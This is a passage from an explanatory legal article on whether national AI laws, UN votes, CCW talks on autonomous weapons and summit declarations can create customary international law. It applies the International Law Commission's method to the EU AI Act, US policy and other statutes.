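# National AI legislation as state practice in the making of international norms

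## How custom becomes law, and where states argue about AI rules

Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten law that binds states. It forms when states across the world behave consistently and accept that international law requires, permits or forbids that behaviour. Custom is older than treaties and still covers areas that they do not. Governments' statutes, regulations, military directives, United Nations votes and summit declarations on artificial intelligence could in principle give rise to custom. Lawyers have a settled method for deciding whether such material amounts to a binding rule.

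Events in the autumn of 2026 show why the method matters. On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, voted on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries backed a call to move to negotiations, five voted against it and nine abstained. The call was addressed to the 128 parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Three weeks later those parties met in Geneva and could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, attributed this to the CCW's consensus rule and to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The parties settled for two more years of drafting and put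 off deciding whether the text will be legally binding.

About five in six UN members had voted the same way, but a small minority could still stop them. Could national laws and conduct produce binding rules on AI without a treaty?

### Treaty, custom and soft law

A treaty is a written agreement between states, and it binds only the states that join it. A country outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), for example, has no obligations under it. Governments can decline to join a treaty, and they can usually leave one they have joined.

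Custom binds every state, including states that played no part in making it. The Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, lists custom among the sources of law the court applies and describes it as "a general practice accepted as law". Custom has no signatories, official text or starting date, so lawyers spend much effort proving that a particular rule exists. The only exception for a single state is to be a persistent objector, meaning a state that openly objects to a rule while it is forming and is exempt for as long as it keeps objecting. A state that first objects after the rule has formed is still bound.

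Soft law is a loose term for declarations, principles and guidelines that states endorse without binding themselves legally. A government that ignores one breaks no law, though it may damage its reputation or annoy an ally.

The legal force of a sentence such as "a human being must make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon" depends on the kind of document it appears in and, for custom, on how states actually behave. In a treaty, it would bind the parties. As a rule of custom, it would bind every nuclear-armed state except any persistent objector. In a summit declaration, it would bind nobody, however many leaders endorsed it.

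### Why custom matters when a treaty is blocked

The standard guide to identifying custom is the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) by the International Law Commission (ILC), which the UN General Assembly created to codify and develop international law. According to the ILC's project summary, *Identification of customary international law*, the commission appointed Michael Wood to lead the work in 2012, sent a first draft to governments for comment in 2016 and adopted sixteen conclusions in 2018. The General Assembly took note of them that December, which is weaker than endorsing them. The conclusions are not binding, but they carry weight because they rest largely on International Court of Justice judgments and because states widely support the method.

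Under the ILC conclusions, a customary rule needs broad and representative acceptance, with little or no objection, but not the support of every state. Some time must pass, though there is no minimum period. A state that knows of a practice affecting its interests and has the chance to protest may count as having accepted it if it stays silent. A treaty, by contrast, binds only states that consent to it, and in a forum that works by consensus, one unwilling state can prevent the others from starting negotiations.

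Custom has grown out of national acts before. In 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the United States had jurisdiction over the natural resources of the continental shelf off its coasts. Other coastal states made their own claims, and by 1969 the ICJ treated a coastal state's rights over its shelf as established law, with Truman's proclamation as the starting point. Ordinary legislation can also count as state practice. In 2012, when the ICJ decided whether Italian courts could hear claims against Germany over wartime acts, it included national statutes on state immunity among the practice of particular significance.

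The parallel with AI is weak, though, because coastal states stood to gain from the continental shelf rule and adopted it readily, while a rule restraining military AI would require its main users to give something up. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report from Geneva, described the countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, as reluctant to accept limits. Those countries are strong candidates for "specially affected states", the states particularly involved in the activity that a rule governs. No one can establish a general practice without taking the conduct of such states into account.

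The failure in Geneva is also evidence about custom, and lawyers can read it in two ways. A government that demands a new treaty may be conceding that no rule exists yet, or it may want to write down a rule that it thinks already binds everyone. Many treaties begin in the second way. The October vote does not show which of these the 163 governments had in mind, because they voted for negotiations on "an instrument", which leaves the legal form open. Jurist cites a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots that found only 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

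### State practice and opinio juris

A rule of custom requires both state practice and opinio juris. Each must be proved separately, because states' conduct does not by itself show why they act that way.

State practice is what a state does or officially says through any of its organs, including legislatures, courts, ministries, armies and regulators. An AI statute is therefore practice, as is a decree, a court ruling, a speech by a foreign minister, guidance to industry or the deployment of a particular weapon. A law counts even if it deals only with people inside the country. Other states have to know of the conduct, though, so a classified directive on targeting software contributes nothing until they learn of it.

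Private conduct does not count as state practice. An AI company's usage policy may affect more people than most national laws, but it counts only if a state takes it up or reacts to it. The same limit applies to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to promote the law of armed conflict. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the Geneva conference had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. That statement was not state practice, though a government's official reply to it would be.

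Opinio juris is a state's acceptance that international law requires, permits or forbids a practice, and not merely that the practice is convenient or polite. The Commission illustrates the difference with the red carpet. Governments roll one out for visiting heads of state, and the practice is widespread, consistent and long-standing. But a host who skipped it would only be rude, because nobody thinks the law requires a carpet. By contrast, ambassadors have legal immunity. Police do not arrest a foreign ambassador even when they want to, and if they did, the ambassador's government would protest that they had broken the law. Such a protest is good evidence that states follow the practice out of a sense of legal duty.

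Legal conviction without practice does not create custom either. If every government declared that the law forbade some use of AI, but most of them kept using AI that way, there would be no customary rule. The Commission calls a legal belief without supporting practice "mere aspiration".

The main difficulty with national AI laws is establishing opinio juris, the belief that international law requires a practice. Suppose a parliament requires labels on AI-made video because voters are worried about fraud. The law adds to state practice, but it doesn't show whether the members thought international law obliged them to act, and most likely the question never came up. Even if fifty parliaments passed the same law for the same reason, the result might still be a widespread practice that international law does not require.

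### International humanitarian law

Many of the AI rules that states argue about concern weapons, and those arguments start from existing law. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all sides once fighting begins, whoever started it and whatever their cause. Those who plan and carry out attacks must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at soldiers and military objects. They must not attack a lawful target if they expect the attack to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions, such as checking what the target is and choosing a time or weapon that puts fewer civilians at risk.

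Much of IHL is in treaties, above all the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their additional protocols of 1977, but its basic rules are also customary law. The United States never ratified the first of the 1977 protocols, which contains the most detailed rules on attacks, but custom still requires it to distinguish civilians from combatants.

None of these rules mentions AI, and states disagree about how much that matters. In Geneva, Jurist reports, Russia contended that existing IHL already governs autonomous technologies, while a majority of participating governments held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The disagreement affects how to interpret a military directive that keeps a human in charge of targeting. On Russia's view, the directive may be only one army's way of carrying out existing duties, but on the majority's view, existing law leaves a gap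 and such directives could be the first practice towards a new rule. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told Agence France-Presse that the drafting ahead should work out which weapons IHL already forbids and which it allows but states could regulate.

### Three places where national positions surface

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding as such. Texts on weapons start in the First Committee, which approves drafts and sends them to the full Assembly for adoption. The Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. States often ask for a recorded vote, which puts each government's position on the public record. The First Committee took recorded votes on 49 of the 63 drafts and decisions it adopted in its 2025 session, according to a United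 Nations press release. Delegates can also explain their votes, as Russia's did on an autonomous weapons text in 2023, according to a United Nations meeting summary. These explanations are often more useful than the vote totals because a delegate may give a legal reason. Under the ILC conclusions, a resolution cannot create custom by itself, but it can serve as evidence of what states accept as law. That evidence needs careful handling, because a yes vote in the Assembly has few consequences for a government, and governments vote yes for many political reasons.

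The CCW is a framework treaty to which the parties can add binding protocols that prohibit or restrict weapons causing unnecessary suffering or striking indiscriminately. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal, and Løvold notes that they adopted their latest protocol in 2003. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), whose participants speak for their governments, works on autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the mandate that the parties gave the group in 2023 to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Since 2024 the Dutch chair has presented and revised a "rolling text" from session to session. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026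 on a text that defines the weapons. Consensus shapes the wording at every stage. In November some parties objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference chose "elaborate" instead. The CCW is slow, but it is a good place to look for opinio juris because delegations that argue over a draft line by line tend to say what they think the law already is.

AI summits are the newest of these forums and the least formal. Governments began the main series at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued it in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A parallel series on military AI started in The Hague, also in 2023. The host government circulates a voluntary declaration, and each state present decides whether to endorse it. The United States and Britain declined to do so in Paris in 2025. The ILC conclusions treat acts adopted at intergovernmental conferences in the same way as resolutions of international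 organisations, whatever their title, so a summit declaration is soft law that can still serve as evidence of custom. It will usually be weaker evidence than an Assembly resolution because fewer states take part. Companies sometimes sign commitments at these meetings too, but those are private conduct.

### From a national law to a claim about custom

Suppose someone claims that custom now requires human control over weapons, or labels on AI-made video. Checking the claim takes five steps.

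1. Name the rule. The exact wording under test is the candidate rule, and small changes matter. "Humans must keep control of autonomous weapons" and "a human must approve every strike" would attract different supporters and different practice.
2. Select the national laws that bear on it. A country may have a long AI statute that leaves its armed forces out altogether, in which case the statute is no help with a rule about weapons.
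3. Test whether the practice is general and whether states accept it as law. This is where most claims about new custom fail.
4. Trace the laws into international positions. A government that legislates for human control at home may vote against the same rule in New York, and the two acts have to be weighed together.
5. Read the sequence for intentions. A state that restricts its own forces before it asks others to do the same has already paid a price for its position. One that calls for a treaty and legislates nothing has not, and other governments may reasonably wonder whether it wants the rule or only the credit for proposing it.

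## Naming the rule and selecting the national laws that bear on it

A candidate rule must be worded precisely enough to tell whether a state has broken it. "International law requires states to regulate AI" is too vague to test because it does not specify whom the rule binds, what they must do or in which situations. Without those details, almost any AI statute can look like support for it.

### What the wording has to settle

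A 1950 ICJ judgment shows how much can depend on exactly which rule a state claims. Colombia had sheltered a Peruvian politician in its embassy in Lima and argued that it could decide, alone and with binding effect on Peru, that his alleged offence was political. Latin American states had often granted asylum in their embassies, so a loosely worded rule about asylum would have had plenty of practice behind it. But on the specific right Colombia claimed, as the United Nations text of the ILC conclusions recounts, the court found states' conduct so contradictory that it could not make out any constant practice.

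The most common error in drafting a candidate rule on AI is to make it bind private persons instead of states. Customary international law binds states and, apart from a few rules such as those on war crimes, places no duties directly on private persons. "AI developers must test their models before release" therefore fails as a candidate, however many countries require such tests. The rule would have to be "Every state must make developers on its territory test their models before release." This is a much bigger claim, because it means that every state without such a law is breaking international law.

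A small change in the conduct a candidate rule requires can change whether a country's practice counts for or against it. In September 2024 Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and one of its options was a new AI act for the whole economy. According to *All country summaries*, from the University of Zurich's AI Policy Observatory, it dropped that plan in December 2025 and chose to update its existing laws. If the candidate rule is "every state must pass a law specifically on AI", Australia's decision is deliberate contrary practice. If the rule is "every state must protect people on its territory from dangerous AI", the decision is at worst neutral, since privacy, consumer and online safety law may provide that protection.

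Legislatures also change their own wording. The EU AI Act originally obliged companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, reduced this to a duty to take measures that support such understanding, so the law of the 27 member states no longer supports a candidate rule that companies must "ensure" it.

A candidate rule that forbids something, such as "no state may use AI to score its citizens' social behaviour", needs a different kind of evidence. States comply with it by doing nothing, and inaction counts as practice only if it is deliberate. Most governments run no such system, but many of them have probably never considered one, so their inaction is not evidence for the rule.

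The situations a law covers also limit which rules it can support. AI statutes mostly deal with commerce and public services in peacetime, so they cannot support a proposed rule that applies "in all circumstances".

### What a law on companies can show about states

The national statutes that the ICJ relied on in 2012 dealt with state immunity. These statutes govern how a country's courts treat other countries, so a parliament that passes one takes a position on an international rule. A parliament that requires sellers of recruitment software to keep records takes no such position. Its law is still state practice, though, and AI statutes can bear on international rules in a few ways.

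National AI laws are most useful as evidence that international law permits states to do something. The text of the AI Act published by the Council of the European Union covers companies that supply AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign suppliers and users when they intend the system's output for use in the EU. South Korea's AI law similarly reaches conduct abroad that affects its market or users. These laws are practice in support of a candidate rule such as "a state may apply its AI rules to foreign firms whose systems affect people on its territory". A lawyer also has to read the reactions of the firms' home governments closely. American officials have often complained that European digital rules burden American companies, but that is different from saying that the EU has no right to make them.

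A statute can also restrain the state. The AI Act bans social scoring by public as well as private bodies and restricts live facial recognition by the police. These rules are state practice on how a government treats individuals, which is the subject of human rights law. But the Act's preamble justifies the bans mostly by reference to "Union values" and rights in the EU's own Charter. A government outside the EU could accept all the facts behind the bans and still deny that those values bind it.

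The remaining possibility, and the most ambitious, is that international law obliges states to control private AI developers and that states carry out this obligation through national statutes.

### The claimed duty to regulate dangerous AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), gives the fullest argument that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. As a candidate rule, this duty would read roughly: "Every state must regulate and supervise AI development on its territory to reduce the risk of human extinction, even while scientists disagree about whether the risk is real."

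Their argument starts from the precautionary principle. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The professors argue that the principle now reaches beyond the environment, because treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety also use it. They also argue that it requires states to act, rather than merely justifying action they choose to take. For this they rely on a 2011 opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber tied precaution to due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care, and applied it wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

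The right to life in human rights law forbids states to kill arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from threats that others create. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, described this protection as a duty of due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats, even those that never lead to a death. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to license, supervise and inspect dangerous activities such as waste sites. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but a state that left them unsupervised would be in breach. The duty would extend to harm abroad, since the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held states responsible for serious damage that activities on their territory cause elsewhere.

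Several parts of this argument can be challenged, and Druzin and colleagues record many of the objections. The legal status of precaution is uncertain. The 2011 opinion identified only a trend towards making it customary law, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. Some scholars confine it to the environment. Others, including the late ICJ judge James Crawford, think it justifies regulation but does not require it.

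The right to life has limits too. In policing cases the European Court has asked whether the authorities knew of a "real and immediate" risk to particular people, and a disputed risk of extinction is not one. The professors respond with a 2022 decision in which the UN committee considered the threat that rising seas posed to Torres Strait Islanders 10 to 15 years ahead. But the committee found no breach of the right to life, because Australia still had time to act.

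Another argument comes from John McGinnis, an American law professor, who contends that the benefits of AI are certain while the risk of extinction is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Critics of precaution often cite Cass Sunstein, who argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle paralyses decision-makers because inaction also carries risks. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein made an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. They read Sunstein fairly, but his exception supports a policy and does not prove a legal duty.

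The main difficulty for custom is the lack of state practice. The article starts from the premise that governments have not regulated AI as a threat to human survival, citing the revocation of President Biden's AI order and the veto of a California safety bill. The professors see this gap as the reason the duty matters, but under the two-element test it is evidence that no such rule has formed. The gap has narrowed a little. The AI Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, and since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Still, very few jurisdictions have such laws, and neither of these is framed as carrying out an international duty.

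The professors' best answer is that they do not need practice specific to AI. States did not have to develop a new custom for each type of dangerous factory, because a general duty to protect life already covered them. The ILC conclusions leave some room for this argument, since they allow deduction "as an aid, to be employed with caution" when a specific rule operates against the background of a more general one that itself rests on practice and acceptance. The disagreement is therefore over whether the general rule is established and whether it covers a risk that scientists dispute.

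A narrower candidate would do better: "States must take reasonable care to prevent activities on their territory, including AI development, from causing foreseeable loss of life." It relies on due diligence, which is better established than precaution. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the ICJ treated the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as custom and, as a University of Auckland summary explains, held that the diffuse causes of climate change were no obstacle to applying it. Protecting human life from software differs from protecting the environment, but the reasoning is close. The narrower wording demands much less, however. A state could choose its own means, and one that relied on ordinary product safety and criminal law might well comply.

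The closest treaty provision is also modest. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires parties to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on certain uses, but not to adopt one.

### Which conduct counts, and how much

Once the rule is worded, the second step is to collect the conduct that bears on it. ILC conclusions 4 to 7 govern the selection, and conclusions 4 to 6 determine whose conduct counts and in what forms. The conduct of provinces and federal units counts as well as that of central government organs, so a Californian statute is conduct of the United States.

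No form of practice automatically outranks the others, so a statute does not take priority over a battlefield deployment because a parliament passed it, or the deployment over the statute because it is more concrete. The weight of each depends on the rule and the circumstances. For a rule about jurisdiction over foreign companies, statutes and court judgments will provide most of the evidence. For a rule about weapons, what armed forces do may matter more than any law a civilian legislature has enacted.

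Secret conduct does not count as state practice, which excludes much military AI for now. In Türkiye, for example, state-owned companies build autonomous drones and advanced targeting systems, but CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions* notes that the official details are classified. A foreign ministry could count a Turkish drone strike it had observed, but not the unseen rules governing it.

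The United Nations commentary adds that the way officials interpret and apply a law sometimes matters more than its text. For example, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, have been law since August 2024. However, the technical standards and national bodies that companies need in order to comply were late, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines have moved to 2027 and 2028. The rules already count as legislative practice, but no regulator is enforcing them yet.

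Finally, conclusion 7 requires lawyers to read a state's practice as a whole. In the 2012 immunity case, Italy relied on a judgment of Greece's Supreme Court that denied Germany immunity for the acts of its armed forces in wartime. But the Greek government had refused to enforce the judgment, a special supreme court had taken the opposite view, and the Supreme Court itself had later changed its position. The ICJ therefore found that Greek practice as a whole contradicted Italy's argument.

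Minor inconsistencies in a state's practice matter less. In a 1951 dispute over Norway's fishing limits, the ICJ gave little weight to a few contradictions in Norwegian practice because the practice had lasted so long and conditions had varied so much. When the organs of a state disagree, the higher ones usually prevail over the lower, and the central government over a province or a federal unit. The executive often has particular weight because it conducts foreign relations, although a country's constitution may give another branch final authority.

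### When EU legislation counts

The conduct of an international organisation counts as practice only in certain cases. The clearest is where member states have given it exclusive power over a subject, so that its acts replace theirs. The commentary gives the EU as an example.

The EU passed the AI Act under its power to harmonise rules for the internal market, which it shares with its members rather than holding exclusively. But the commentary also covers powers that are equivalent in function to those of a state, and the power to pass a regulation that applies directly in 27 countries fits that description well. An organisation's practice also carries more weight when many members support it, and national governments voted on the AI Act in the Council.

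A lawyer can treat the EU AI Act as the practice of the EU or of the 27 member states that apply it, but counting both would count the same conduct twice. Even counting 27 states can overstate worldwide agreement, because the Act came from a single negotiation in a single region. It is weaker evidence of such agreement than 27 governments on different continents adopting the same rule separately.

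### The laws in force

In December 2026 these were among the main civilian instruments.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument and date of effect | Whom it mainly binds | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, in force since August 2024; bans apply since February 2025 | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems, including public bodies and some foreign firms | Outside the Act |
| China | Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and, since August 2023, generative AI | Providers of online services to the public | Outside the subject of the rules |
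| South Korea | AI Basic Act, January 2026 | AI businesses, including foreign firms that affect Korean users | Outside the act if solely for defence or national security |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Mainly the government; companies must cooperate but face no fines | No express exclusion |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence, March 2026 | Developers, suppliers and users of AI systems | Outside the law if solely for defence or security |
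| Italy | Law 132, October 2025, which supplements the AI Act | Public bodies, employers and professionals, among others | Outside the law, but constitutional rights still apply |
| US federal government | Take It Down Act, May 2025; executive orders | Online platforms and people who publish intimate images; the orders bind federal agencies | Separate Pentagon directives |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, January 2026 | Developers of the largest AI models | Beyond a US state's power |

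These laws cover the same subject but have little content in common. *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance* (Sun and Yusufu, 2026) contrasts an American model built around innovation, a European one that grades AI systems by risk, and a Chinese one that gives development and security equal weight. China still has no single AI law, and Japan's act is closer to an industrial policy than to the EU AI Act.

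These laws also make little use of international law. The AI Act refers to it when explaining why military systems are excluded. Japan's act requires the government to write guidelines in keeping with international norms, but "international norms" can include soft law. Neither passage presents the act's civilian duties as already required by customary international law.

The number of countries with AI laws depends heavily on how an AI law is defined. *AI legislation*, a ranking by the consumer technology website Comparitech, covered 178 countries. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, only 33 of them had comprehensive AI legislation, and 27 of those were EU members. Counting the EU as one legislator reduces the total from 33 to seven. Kazakhstan, whose law dates from January 2026, was among the highest scorers outside the EU.

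Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2025) found comprehensive laws in three of 14 jurisdictions. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) applies a much broader criterion, counting enacted laws in G20 countries that automated searches find through terms such as "machine learning", followed by manual checks. It warns that the total does not show how important each law is. The series is useful for tracking legislative activity but cannot show support for a particular rule, because a law that funds AI research and a law that bans an AI product each add one to the total.

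### The United States as a single state

American policy on civilian AI is a good test of conclusion 7 because its parts conflict. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and ordered agencies to remove policies that hindered American AI innovation.

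Congress has legislated narrowly on AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them.

Much of the broader regulation has come from the states. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. A year later he signed the milder transparency law that now applies. Texas has banned certain harmful uses of AI, and other states have legislated on deepfakes, privacy and discrimination.

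The federal government has tried to override some state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, according to AgentScout's *Global AI Regulation Tracker*, the White House sent Congress a blueprint for federal legislation that would leave state child protection laws in place.

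Suppose the candidate rule is "every state must require developers of the most capable AI models to assess and disclose serious risks". In 2024 an advocate could have cited a presidential order as evidence that the United States supported the rule. That order has since been revoked, and the federal executive is fighting state regulation, so the advocate is left with a Californian statute. Conclusion 7 gives more weight to the central government and the executive, so the statute is not enough to count the United States as a supporter. At best American practice is inconsistent and counts for little, and a critic could reasonably classify it as contrary.

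The advocate probably could not excuse these contradictions as the ICJ excused Norway's. Norway's inconsistencies were scattered over a long period and had ordinary explanations. The United States deliberately reversed its position within 15 months, on the very point that the candidate rule addresses. Its case is closer to that of Greece, where the later acts of the highest authorities outweighed one earlier judgment.

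The same US record looks consistent, however, if the proposed rule is instead that a state may regulate AI companies operating on its territory. Biden, Trump, Congress and the Californian legislature have all acted on that assumption, though they disagree about which level of government should use the power. International law treats the United States as one state, so their disagreement does not weaken the permission. A state's practice is consistent or inconsistent only in relation to a particular rule, so the rule has to be worded before the practice can be assessed.

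### Why the AI Act leaves military systems out

The AI Act does not cover AI systems supplied or used for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, the Act can cover one use of a system and not another. It applies when a police force borrows a military surveillance tool, but not when an army adapts a civilian image classifier to find targets.

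Recital 24, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, gives two reasons for this exclusion. National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaty, and defence policy is subject to public international law, which the preamble calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The EU's choice not to restrict military AI in the Act therefore does not mean it accepted that armies may use the technology as they like.

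The EU's exclusion of military AI is deliberate, and the ILC conclusions accept deliberate inaction as practice. But the EU only declined to legislate, which does not show how its members' armies behave or what the EU thinks the law requires of them. A member state could support a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons and still insist that the EU should not regulate its army. The exclusion is therefore not evidence for or against a rule requiring human control over weapons.

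Recital 24 provides a little positive evidence, because it is an official statement, in legislation that national governments approved, that international law governs military AI. It does not help settle the Geneva dispute over whether existing IHL is sufficient.

The subtitle of Burri (2022), a chapter by the international lawyer Thomas Burri in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, describes ethics diffusing into domestic law and sidelining international law. On military AI, however, the final Act refers the question back to international law. Evidence of what states accept in that area therefore has to come from military directives, defence legislation and the conduct of armed forces. The exclusions in the South Korean, Vietnamese and Italian laws support the same conclusion.

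### Common mistakes in selecting practice

The simplest mistake is to count bills as laws. Brazil's Senate approved a broad AI bill in December 2024, but the AI Policy Observatory recorded in mid-2025 that it still needed the lower house's approval and the president's signature. Colombia's government introduced its own bill in May 2025, and Türkiye's parliament had a draft from June 2024. Maps of AI regulation often group such countries with the EU. The same mistake can appear in careful rankings. Comparitech gave Denmark an extra point partly for a copyright reform that it described as still under way.

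A government bill has some value as evidence, because introducing it is official conduct and a minister's speech in its favour may reveal a legal view. But it is a different kind of practice from an enacted law, and it may lapse at the next election. An opposition member's bill may be no evidence of the state's position.

Private codes cause more confusion, partly because governments are often involved in them. Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard binds nobody, but the government issued it, so it counts as state guidance to the private sector, while a company's promise to follow it is not state practice. Technical standards need the same care. Under the ILC conclusions, a body is a state organ if national law gives it that status, and private bodies are also covered while they exercise public authority. China's detailed safety requirements for generative AI came from a national standards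 committee, so a lawyer would need to check the committee's status in Chinese law before citing them. European standards bodies are private associations, and their work becomes relevant only when public authorities adopt or rely on it.

Laws with similar titles or structures may also not contain the same rule. Brazil's bill drew heavily on the AI Act, and both texts ban social scoring. But the AI Act has four levels of risk, while the bill names only excessive and high risk. The bill also gives affected people individual rights and creates its own rules on liability for damage. A lawyer could cite both texts to support a ban on social scoring, but not to show that custom requires a single "risk-based approach to AI".

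Laws on the same problem can impose very different rules, as those against AI-made sexual images show. The American Take It Down Act applies to the person who publishes an image and the platform that hosts it. The EU's amendment of July 2026 instead forbids companies to market AI systems that are intended to make such images, or that foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. The American law could therefore support a candidate rule requiring states to punish the publication of these images, but not one requiring them to keep the tools off the market.

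## Testing whether a practice is general and accepted as law

Suppose a lawyer has settled the wording of a candidate rule and found 30 states whose laws match it. Whether 30 is enough depends on how many states have had occasion to act, which important states are missing and why the 30 acted as they did. ILC conclusions 8 to 10 cover these points, and the ICJ has considered them in several disputes where national acts were the main evidence.

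### How widespread and uniform the practice must be

Under conclusion 8, a practice is general if it is widespread, representative and consistent. The Commission set no minimum number of states, because states have occasion to act on some matters far more often than on others. A rule on diplomacy needs evidence from a great many states, since all of them deal with foreign diplomats, but a rule on satellite launches could rest on much less because few states launch satellites. The participating states should include those that have had the chance to apply the rule.

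Representative practice comes from different regions and from states with opposed interests. In its commentary, the Commission gives the example of foreign investment, where a lawyer has to look at the practice of both the countries that export capital and those that receive it. It adds that the term "specially affected" does not refer to a state's power. On that reasoning, countries where armies use a new weapon may have as good a claim to the label as the countries that build it.

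Practice must be virtually uniform to count as consistent. In the 1951 fisheries dispute between Britain and Norway, Britain argued that a state could close off a bay as its own waters only if the mouth was no more than ten miles wide. Some states used that limit, but others had chosen different ones, so the ICJ held that the ten-mile rule was not general international law.

A customary rule can survive some breaches. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the use of force, the International Court of Justice said that states' conduct need only be generally consistent with a rule. A government that breaks a rule but denies the facts or pleads an exception supports the rule, because it accepts that it needs an excuse. It weakens the rule if it instead says that no such rule exists.

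The examples also have to be alike, because a law on one problem is poor evidence of a rule on a related one. This point decided two of the cases below.

### Why states follow the practice

Conclusion 9 requires states to act out of a sense of legal right or obligation. Obeying a national statute does not show this. Officials enforce an AI law because it is the law of their country. Likewise, a state that honours a treaty it has joined may only be keeping its promise. The conduct looks the same whether or not a customary rule exists, so it cannot show that one does. Conduct is better evidence of a customary rule when a state follows a treaty it never joined and offers no other explanation.

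A 1960 ICJ judgment illustrates how long-standing conduct can fail this test. Portugal held small enclaves surrounded by Indian territory and claimed a right to send troops and armed police across that territory, as it had done repeatedly. But it had needed permission each time, and the court held that this was incompatible with a right, even though the authorities had always granted permission. A national policy that ministers may waive whenever they like raises a similar doubt, since the government seems to regard the policy as its own choice.

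The clearest evidence of opinio juris is an official public statement that custom requires, permits or forbids the conduct. Conclusion 10 also lists military manuals, diplomatic correspondence, court judgments and the published opinions of government lawyers, although such an opinion counts for little if the government ignored it. If a government follows a practice while saying that no rule obliges it to, the statement may cancel the conduct's value as evidence of custom.

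The Commission describes national legislation as "most often the product of political choices", but accepts a statute as valuable evidence where the state has specified that custom requires the law or that the law gives effect to custom. A minister might do this when introducing the bill, so a lawyer studying an AI act should read the preamble and the parliamentary record as well as the operative articles.

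Other states' silence is evidence of acceptance only where they had a reason to respond. Vietnam's rules for companies that sell recruitment software in Vietnam give Brazil no reason to protest, so Brazil's silence does not show that it accepts the practice as law.

Inaction is especially hard to interpret. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, Turkey had prosecuted a French ship's officer after a fatal collision on the high seas. France argued that custom forbade this, citing how rarely states had brought such prosecutions. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, replied that this showed only that states had often abstained, not that they felt obliged to.

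### The Truman Proclamation and the North Sea cases

President Truman's 1945 proclamation on the continental shelf began as one government's claim. Five years later, the American Branch of the International Law Association (1950) cited many state acts consistent with it, some claiming more than the United States had, and found no objections. The International Court of Justice (1969) noted that the proclamation was not the first of its kind but gave it special status because its main idea, that a coastal state has an original and exclusive right to the shelf off its shores, had prevailed over all others.

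Other coastal states also stood to gain from the right Truman claimed, so they could accept it by making the same claim. When a state claimed more than the United States had, its claim supported the American one only where the two overlapped.

The 1969 case concerned a different rule about the same seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to set their North Sea shelf boundaries with West Germany by equidistance, using a line on which every point is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. West Germany's coast curves inwards, so equidistance lines drawn from both sides converge and leave it a small area. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf contained the equidistance method, but West Germany was not a party. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the method bound it anyway, as custom. The court disagreed by 11 votes to 6, according to Refworld's *Analysis of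 North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*.

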